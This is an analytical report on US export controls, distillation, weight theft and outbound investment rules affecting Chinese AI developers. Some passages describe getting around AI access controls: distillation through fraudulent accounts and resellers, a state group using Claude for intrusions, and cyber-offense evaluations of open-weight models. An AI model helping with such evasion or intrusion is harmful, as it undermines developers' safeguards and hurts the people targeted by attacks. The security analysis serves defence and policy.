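The Commerce Department could remove both models in an evening with a letter because one company controlled them and that company was subject to American law. The department did not have to find any shipments or persuade an ally. The same approach can work with a handful of developers. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, though it did not want this to become the normal procedure.

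The main advantage of controlling access is speed, but a customer who loses one service can switch to the next best. During the shutdown, foreign customers could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two American models available without a licence. To deny a foreign government advanced AI in general, Commerce would have had to send letters to every American developer with a comparable model.

The harm fell largely on Americans and their allies. Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public, lost about 19 days of sales of its best product. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit that month that an America able to "turn off the switch" from one day to the next would harm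 its own AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. As with GPS, the possibility of losing a service gives foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier, even if the first is better.

IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors also warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Nineteen days is short compared with their lag of several months. The order did not stop Anthropic from working on its next model, though it kept the company's foreign staff away from its newest models for two weeks. Lost trust among customers is a more plausible long-term harm. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told his followers that the order could also persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, which would help Chinese developers more than a short interruption in sales.

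The letter did not limit what foreign developers could train. At most, it denied them the outputs of two American models, which they might have used as training material or for help with programming. Chinese developers kept releasing their own models, which Commerce could not have withdrawn with a letter. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

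## What can replace a withheld model

A foreign user who loses access to an American model can run another developer's published model, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, steal a copy of the weights, or train a model from scratch. These options differ in cost and in what the user still lacks afterward.

| Substitute | What the user gets | What the user needs | What the user still lacks |
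|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | A complete model to keep | Chips to run it | The last few months of progress |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | A model of its own, training chips, access to the stronger model's service | The weights, and any skill the service does not show |
| Theft | The withheld model itself | An insider or a successful break-in, and chips | Updates, and the know-how to make the next model |
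| Its own training | A model it fully controls | Money, chips, data and researchers | The leaders' pace |

### Running a published model

Nearly all the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. When AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the cyber skills of open-weight models in July, it chose Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the most likely leaders. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 that month. At least three other Chinese developers, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, also publish models near the open-weight frontier. The best-known American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking passed it on Epoch AI's index three months later.

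A user who loses access to one of the six competing developers' models can easily switch to another's. But all six developers are under the same government's authority, so a state that fears a ban by that government effectively has only one supplier.

Many programmers have already switched to open-weight models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many developers' models, so changing model there takes almost no effort. The figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor measure of China's share of all AI use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of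 the responding companies ran most of their workloads on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own hardware.

The best evidence on how well an open-weight model can replace a closed one for dangerous work is the July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. Their Chrome test, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for progress towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report.

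On the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

An attacker who can keep trying may not need the better model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 12 independent attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the best American model. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for a 10% rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts would also alert the defenders of a real network, and they don't help much with tasks that K3 never completed, such as taking full control of the Chrome targets.

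The comparison also overstates the American models' advantage for an ordinary attacker. The evaluators switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public gets the models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Anyone can now keep a copy, but running it is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected processors. At about $70,000 per installed Blackwell chip, 64 would cost roughly $4.5 million before electricity and staff. A government or bank can afford this, but most small users will rent the service from a hosting company, which can refuse customers just as a closed developer can.

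### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that a developer can do this without the teacher's source code or internal parameters. Export controls on weights therefore do not prevent it.

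Each answer shows the student how the teacher handled one problem. After enough examples, the student can handle similar problems, and its developer avoids much of the trial and error that the teacher's developer paid for. But the student learns little about tasks that nobody gave the teacher or that the teacher's service refused. The student also has to be a capable model already, so its developer still pays for the initial training.

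The Decoder raises the possibility that these limits help explain K3's weakness in hacking. American services block many requests for exploits, so a student model trained on their answers would have few examples in its training data. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled its models, according to Lawfare. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending over 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it said the three had gained access through resellers.

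| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the three from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It described this evidence but did not publish it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

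Distillation is cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 16 million exchanges would give a developer 32 billion tokens of training material. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost $480,000, which a developer would gladly pay for even a modest improvement.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. On the same assumption, DeepSeek obtained about 300 million tokens from Claude, a tiny amount compared with the trillions that developers use in initial training. Well-chosen examples can have a large effect, and DeepSeek may have used other American models as well. But Anthropic's February figures alone are weak evidence that DeepSeek depends on distillation.

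The US government has made that claim about Chinese developers in general. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies. According to MeriTalk, a joint advisory issued by the FBI and two other agencies on 8 September said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy because the campaigns were so large. The size of the campaigns is poor evidence for this because they cost so little.

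Anthropic widened its accusations in September, when it said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one campaign involved the company's newest class of models.

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation "is a common practice" among companies worldwide, including American ones, and accused Washington of double standards, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts in its reply. The charge of double standards has some basis, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books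 from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). But that history has no bearing on how much Chinese models gained from Claude.

The United States has so far only threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no company for distillation by mid-October.

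The developers' own defences may be having more effect. Anthropic began limiting customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Similar safeguards helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and the new chip rule could push its release into 2027, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model of 750 billion weights, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai had an alternative to distillation, but the claim needs outside testing.

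Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because training on millions of answers takes advanced chips and because the progress that critics credit to Chinese efficiency came partly from American models. The first point is sound, although distillation needs far fewer chips than initial training. If the second is also right, chip controls work better than they seem to, but only as long as developers can also protect their models' outputs.

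### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model, including capabilities that the provider blocks in its public service. The thief can also train other models on its outputs without limit, since no provider is monitoring the requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

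| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a malicious insider | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
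| SL5 | A top state agency in a priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Only the top two security levels are enough for a control on exports to a rival great power. RAND thought developers would need help from government security agencies and years of work to reach SL5.

Laboratories seldom rate themselves on this scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal groups and most insiders but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. That roughly corresponds to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These were targets and do not show what level the company had reached.

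Attacks have probably become cheaper since RAND estimated their costs. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Work that RAND assigned to ten people might now take two or three. Google's security researchers said in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' assets, including model weights, according to CNN.

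Developers can make theft less likely by keeping fewer copies. If a model runs in 50 data centers and each has a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 39%. With five data centers it falls to 5%. But a developer with customers around the world has commercial reasons to run the model in many places.

The size of the file also gives some protection. Copying 2.8 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about six hours. If the developer limits transfers out of its secure systems to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes 26 days, and its staff have much longer to notice.

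### Training a model from scratch

Training one's own model avoids dependence on any foreign developer, but matching the leaders costs more every year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. They put the price of a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3–5 billion and its power demand at 130–180 megawatts.

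An older level of ability is much cheaper to reach. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which means a factor of 2.8 a year. The older frontier models were also smaller projects to begin with. Together these trends give

cost of matching the frontier of L years ago = today's frontier cost ÷ (3.5 × 2.8)^L

Training a model to match an older frontier costs about a tenth as much for each year the developer is behind. If a frontier run costs $1 billion, a developer can match last year's frontier for about $100 million and the frontier of two years ago for about $10 million. These figures apply only if the developer knows the leaders' methods, and they leave out salaries and failed experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the total cost of development.

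A state that can download a good open-weight model has little reason to spend even $100 million on matching last year's frontier, unless it wants its own engineers to learn how to train large models in case foreign developers stop publishing theirs.

### Why one copy is enough

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, and programmers around the world were soon adapting them. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

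If a state agency steals a model's weights and keeps the copy secret, the control on that model still works against everyone else, but it stops working once someone publishes the weights.

The developer regains part of its lead when it releases a better model that nobody has copied. Suppose it releases one every six months and each leaks after two months. Outsiders then have the latest model for four months out of every six. If better security delays each leak to five months after release, they have it for one month out of every six.

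Open-weight models generally trail closed ones by about four months, so preventing a leak of a model's weights after the fourth month achieves little. Security is more useful for skills such as exploit development, where open-weight models are further behind.

Outsiders can also use a copied model to help them catch up with later ones, by having it write training material, grade answers and produce code for their own next model. The lead the developer regains is therefore likely to be somewhat shorter than the one it lost.

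### What China loses

A ban on sharing American model weights with China has little direct effect, because the leading American developers were never going to share them. Chinese users can turn to domestic models that are some months behind the American ones. The loss is largest in hacking and other fields where the Chinese models are weakest.

Restricting access to American services has a greater effect on Chinese developers, since it deprives them of models whose outputs they could use to train their own. But a government restriction adds little where the American company already refuses Chinese customers, as Anthropic does. The company's ability to detect customers who hide where they are from matters more.

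Controlling weights cannot keep China from having advanced models. The United States can at best preserve a lead of some months. Just Security describes the narrower goal of keeping abilities extracted from American models out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Even that is difficult once a Chinese company has trained those abilities into a model and published it.

### The choices of states without frontier developers

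All 50 of the top-ranked models in the *Sovereign AI Index*, which CNAS published in April 2026, come from the United States or China. Outside those two countries, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. About 70% of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data center therefore often only shifts its dependence from American services to American chips and software.

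The Emirates have spent the most but still need permission to get American chips. They have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and have published their own Falcon models. They accepted export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures for smaller states.

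| Measure | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A national data center that runs open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company cuts off a service |
| Adapting an open-weight model to national languages | Under $10 million per model | Foreign developers neglect a small market |
| A testing institute and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or operate the models they have |
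| Legal control over data | Modest | Foreign companies can see sensitive information |

The United Kingdom has taken most of these steps. Its public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in a year, mainly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide roughly half the computing power that Will DePue's group thinks Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. If that uncertain estimate is right, Britain could supply the computing power for a model of K3's class by devoting most of the machine to it for a long period, provided it had Moonshot's methods. But a frontier cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much electricity as Isambard-AI.

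The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 made open-weight models more attractive to such states. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They treat all three as responses to the order, though it can have affected only the timing and advertising, since nobody can train and test a large model in a day. Like Rio's model, Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think are built on Qwen.

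Washington could also make Chinese open-weight models less useful as a replacement. After reports in July 2026 that it might restrict them, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies objected that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite that same week. By October, according to Zhou, Washington had chosen to limit government purchases rather than impose a general ban. If it went further and made allies follow, a country that relied on an American hosting company for Kimi K3 could lose it as suddenly as it had lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them.

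### If Chinese developers stop publishing

Chinese developers publish their weights partly to reach foreign customers they don't have enough chips to serve. They would have less reason to publish if they had more computing power or needed more revenue. Beijing might also order them to stop, for example if someone used a Chinese open-weight model to attack Chinese targets, as analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski have warned.

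If Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. If the best open-weight model is four months behind when publication stops, it will be 16 months behind a year later unless other developers fill the gap. By the cost formula above, matching the frontier of 16 months earlier costs about a twentieth as much as a current frontier run. Companies such as Mistral, or a group of governments, could plausibly pay that, so a Chinese halt would probably set open-weight models back by about a year without ending them.

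There are small signs that Chinese developers are retreating from open release. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Moonshot attached its own licence terms to Kimi K3, whereas Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. Alibaba and Moonshot have ordinary commercial reasons for these choices, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite no case of Beijing ordering a developer to withhold a model.

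## Restricting investment and access to the dollar system

A Chinese developer can raise money from investors in dozens of countries, but its dollar payments to foreign suppliers almost always pass through American banks. The United States has restricted investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. It could also impose blocking sanctions to cut developers off from dollar payments, but it has not yet imposed them on any leading Chinese developer.

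### The rule in force since January 2025

The outbound investment rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). An American partner in a Hong Kong venture fund therefore may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American investor, even if the rule does not cover the fund. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making banned investments.

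The rule covers investments in companies connected to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the kinds of deal covered: purchases of shares or rights to shares, loans that give the lender an owner's rights (ordinary bank loans are not listed), new operations in China, joint ventures, and stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in such companies.

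The Treasury does not review deals in advance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) points out. Investors have to find out what the Chinese company does and decide for themselves whether the law allows the deal. If the deal is allowed but notifiable, they must report it within 30 days of completing it. For AI companies, the tests depend on the systems a company develops, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

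| Test | Investment banned | Investment allowed with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^23 operations |
| Training compute, mainly on biological sequence data | Over 10^24 operations | Over 10^23 operations |
| Military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed only for this use, or the company intends it | Designed for this use among others |
| Other intended uses | None | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robots |

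Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking each took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. If compute were the only test, an American could have bought a stake in either developer and notified the Treasury afterwards. Qwen3-Max probably exceeded the threshold for prohibition, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but its developer, Alibaba, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and the rule exempts publicly traded shares.

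The upper threshold of 10^25 operations has since begun to apply to the younger companies too. Will DePue's group roughly estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on the equivalent of 4,500 Nvidia B200 chips. If so, and if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the training run passed the threshold in about 29 days.

Besides listed shares, the rule exempts a passive partner's stake in a fund if it is no more than $2 million or if the fund promises not to use the partner's money for banned deals. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, describe guidance from December 2025 under which the exemption for listed shares also covers new shares that a listed company issues later, if they are of the same class as those already trading. Americans can therefore put new money into a Chinese developer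 once it has gone public. They lose the exemption if they gain the right to appoint a director, but not if they can only nominate one, as other minority shareholders can.

The U.S. outbound investment programme received about 100 notifications for AI and semiconductors together in its first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury announced the programme's first penalty in October 2026. Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, paid $200,000 for failing to report that a Chinese fund it controlled had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a robotics and AI company in Shanghai. The investment itself appears to have been legal, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*. A fine of more than twice the investment will make other funds report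 more carefully, but it is little evidence of how well the Treasury can find a deal that someone has tried to hide.

### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The programme began as an executive order, which any president could have revoked. Congress wrote it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, signed on 18 December 2025. The Act lasts seven years and requires new regulations by 13 March 2027. It extends the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

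The law firm Steptoe expected adding the new countries to make little difference, since sanctions already kept most American investors out of them. That is now less certain for Russia. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia in October 2026 after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury proposed to restrict investment there.

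Egan and colleagues thought the Act would mostly write the existing programme into law, but the Treasury's draft of 22 October 2026 goes much further. It would abolish the compute thresholds and the list of uses, and ban covered investment in any Chinese company that develops any AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The Treasury also finds it harder than before to tell what a system will be used for.

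The draft definition of an AI system includes robots, self-driving cars and any application that runs on a model. A company in China that sells a customer-service agent built on someone else's model would count as a developer if its product extends what the model can do. The only explicit exception is for companies that use a purchased system for internal, non-commercial purposes. Holland & Knight concludes that the ban would probably reach most companies in China with an AI-enabled product.

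| Investment by an American | Rule in force | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in a private developer whose largest model took 4 × 10^24 operations | Allowed with notice | Banned |
| $5 million in a private company that builds agents on another firm's model | Often outside the rule | Banned |
| Alibaba shares bought on an exchange | Allowed | Allowed |
| $1 million as a passive partner in a foreign fund | Allowed | Usually allowed, but not clearly if the fund already owns banned stakes |
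| An ordinary bank loan to a developer | Allowed | Allowed |

The draft rule would make even a $10,000 stake in a private AI company illegal. Wiseman and Tang reported that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, but that threshold covers only deals that require notice, and the draft has no such category for AI. Holland & Knight points out that the exemption for smaller investments therefore gives AI investors no relief.

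A flat ban is easier to follow than a compute test, because outside investors can rarely check how many operations a developer used. But it is an imprecise way to protect national security, since it treats the maker of a translation app the same as a frontier laboratory. A ban would also end the notifications from which the Treasury now learns which Americans are investing in smaller Chinese AI companies and on what terms.

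The draft would also make it harder for a company to avoid the rule by moving its registered office. It would cover companies that a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, and those whose main business or management is in China. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the current rule applies until a final rule takes effect.

### American money before the rule

A 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, about 17% of all such deals. The 401 deals totaled $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money the companies raised.

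The 37% counts the full value of every round that included an American investor, because investors seldom disclose who paid what. The American contribution must have been smaller, but the data do not show by how much. Most of the deals were venture capital, meaning early investments in private companies. They date from before large language models became the centre of the industry, so the study shows how open the market used to be.

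American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, before the Treasury's rule began. During that period, Beijing cracked down on its internet companies, the Chinese economy slowed, and interest rates rose worldwide. American investors also knew from August 2023 that restrictions were coming, because President Biden signed the executive order that month, 17 months before the rule took effect.

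This timing makes the rule's own effect very hard to estimate. Comparing investment before and after January 2025 would miss the investors who left early and count losses with other causes as effects of the rule. Comparing deals just above and just below the compute thresholds would be better, but there are only about 100 notifications, and most companies do not publish their training compute.

Even a complete American withdrawal would leave many other suppliers of capital. If the United States had really provided 37% of the money, and investors' money were as interchangeable as in the earlier example (s = 50), then by the price formula the withdrawal would raise the cost of capital by only about 1%.

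### Who pays for Chinese developers now

Chinese developers get their money from parent companies, the state, the stock market and investors in the Gulf. The table lists some of the larger sums announced by companies or reported in the press. Private companies have probably raised more than it shows.

| Developer | Main sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its shopping and cloud businesses | A plan from February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI over three years |
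| ByteDance | Advertising on its apps | A reported plan to invest 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Not published |
| Moonshot AI | Alibaba and venture funds | About $800 million from Alibaba for some 36% of the company, by March 2024 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | City governments, a Saudi fund, Hong Kong listing | At least 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) from three cities' funds in March 2025; $558 million from its listing in January 2026 |
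| MiniMax | Alibaba, an Abu Dhabi fund, Hong Kong listing | $619 million from its listing in January 2026 |

Alibaba and ByteDance need no outside investors. DeepSeek funded its best-known models with a trading firm's profits, which an investment ban cannot cut off. Younger companies such as Moonshot depend more on outside investors, but one of Moonshot's largest investors is Alibaba.

Chinese state investment in AI developers is partly a response to American pressure. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and two months later funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it. Beijing also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) that January. State investors may be slower and more political than private ones. They may want a developer to open an office in their city or buy Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's failed training run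 on Huawei hardware suggests that meeting such requests can set a developer back.

A Hong Kong listing takes a company largely out of the investment rule's reach, since Americans can then buy its shares on the exchange. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) expects the draft rule to most affect private and venture deals and those made shortly before a listing. Chinese developers will probably list earlier as a result. The rule could then delay American investment more than prevent it, though companies still too small to list would lose American investors.

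Gulf investors have put money into both American and Chinese developers. The venture arm of Saudi Aramco joined a $400 million round for Zhipu in 2024, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was among the first large buyers of MiniMax's shares. The United States has some leverage over these investors, because the Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips. Washington could ask for similar limits on investment, using its strong position in chips to make up for its weak position in capital.

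Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about $1.2 billion from their listings, less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026. But either listing raised enough to buy the 4,500 Blackwell chips that Moonshot may have used for Kimi K3, which would cost roughly $315 million at $70,000 each. Renting them for a few months would cost much less. A Chinese developer with a billion dollars probably finds it harder to get advanced chips than to raise another billion.

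Other governments could make the American ban stronger by joining it. The COINS Act directs the administration to seek similar rules abroad, and the European Union has asked its members to review their companies' outbound investments. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Rhodium Group expects Washington to press trading partners to adopt matching controls, partly because American companies will complain that European rivals can still invest. A coalition would have to include the Gulf states, Singapore and Japan to have much effect, and it could never include the Chinese state, which is one of the largest investors.

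### Skill and contacts

The Treasury bases its case less on the amount of money than on the "intangible benefits" American investors bring to help companies succeed, such as help with management and access to a network of customers, engineers and later investors. This is why the rule lets an American buy a billion dollars' worth of Alibaba shares but not take a seat on a start-up's board. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly to the Associated Press that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

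There is good evidence that involved investors help companies. In a 2016 study, the economists Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend found that when a new airline route in the United States made it quicker for venture investors to visit companies they had already invested in, those companies produced about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited those patents about 6% more often. New routes open for reasons that have little to do with any one start-up, so the extra visits are the likely cause. But the effects were modest, and the companies and investors were all American.

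Chinese developers can also get much of this help at home. The Silicon Valley firm Sequoia separated from its Chinese branch in 2023. The branch, renamed HongShan, lost the American money and brand but kept its offices, contacts and partners, who knew how to build a Chinese technology company. It later invested in Moonshot.

The argument is most convincing for skills that few people outside the United States have, such as running a very large training cluster or selling software to American companies. Venture investors seldom know how to run such a cluster themselves, so the rule may do more to keep Chinese developers out of foreign markets than to slow the training of their models.

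### Manus and Beijing's limits on foreign money

Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers, became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent that used other companies' models to carry out long tasks on a computer. The next month the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and the Treasury began asking whether the deal broke the new rule.

That was hard to answer for two reasons. The company had not trained a large model of its own, so it was doubtful whether it "developed" an AI system in the rule's sense. It also moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury then struggled to justify its review. The October draft would resolve both doubts against the investor by counting a company that extends another firm's model as a developer, and by covering any company whose business or management is mainly in China, wherever it is registered.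 A start-up that had moved its staff and customers abroad could still fall outside the rule, unless a Chinese person controlled it.

The Chinese government posed the larger obstacle. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and overseas investment, and in April 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Manus's move to Singapore had thus weakened the American government's claim to authority over it without ending China's.

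Beijing has long restricted foreign ownership of internet services, so many Chinese technology companies sell foreigners shares in an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business but does not own it. Since 2023, companies have also had to file their plans with China's securities regulator before listing abroad. Rhodium Group says Beijing is building up its own outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's.

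China's rules reduce what foreigners will pay for a stake in its AI companies. A venture fund makes its profit when it sells its stake, usually to a larger company or on the stock market, and after the Manus case it has to allow for the chance that Beijing will forbid a sale to an American buyer. Both governments are therefore driving American venture capital out of Chinese AI. Washington wants to deny China the investors' help, and Beijing wants to keep Chinese technology and engineers from leaving. The Treasury's restrictions account for only part of the decline in investment.

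### How blocking sanctions stop a payment

Suppose a Chinese developer owes a Malaysian data center $10 million for rented chips. The developer's bank in Beijing keeps its dollars in an account at a correspondent bank, a bank in New York that makes payments for it. The Beijing bank takes the money from the developer's account and sends the New York bank a payment order, normally over SWIFT. The New York bank passes the dollars to the correspondent of the data center's bank, and the data center's bank then credits the data center. Neither company has any business in the United States, but the money has moved between two accounts there.

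The president can interrupt this by declaring a national emergency and issuing an order that describes whom the government may block. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then adds the developer's name to its list. Every American bank checks payments against the list, so the New York bank will find the name. It must then freeze the $10 million and report it, and neither the data center nor the developer gets the money. The block also applies automatically to any company at least half owned by blocked parties.

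Banks take US sanctions seriously because violating them is expensive. The French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

The developer could offer to pay in yuan or ringgit, which need no American bank. To deter this, the United States can use secondary sanctions, threatening foreign banks with penalties for serving a blocked party even if the payment does not pass through the United States. The heaviest penalty is the loss of the bank's correspondent account in New York.

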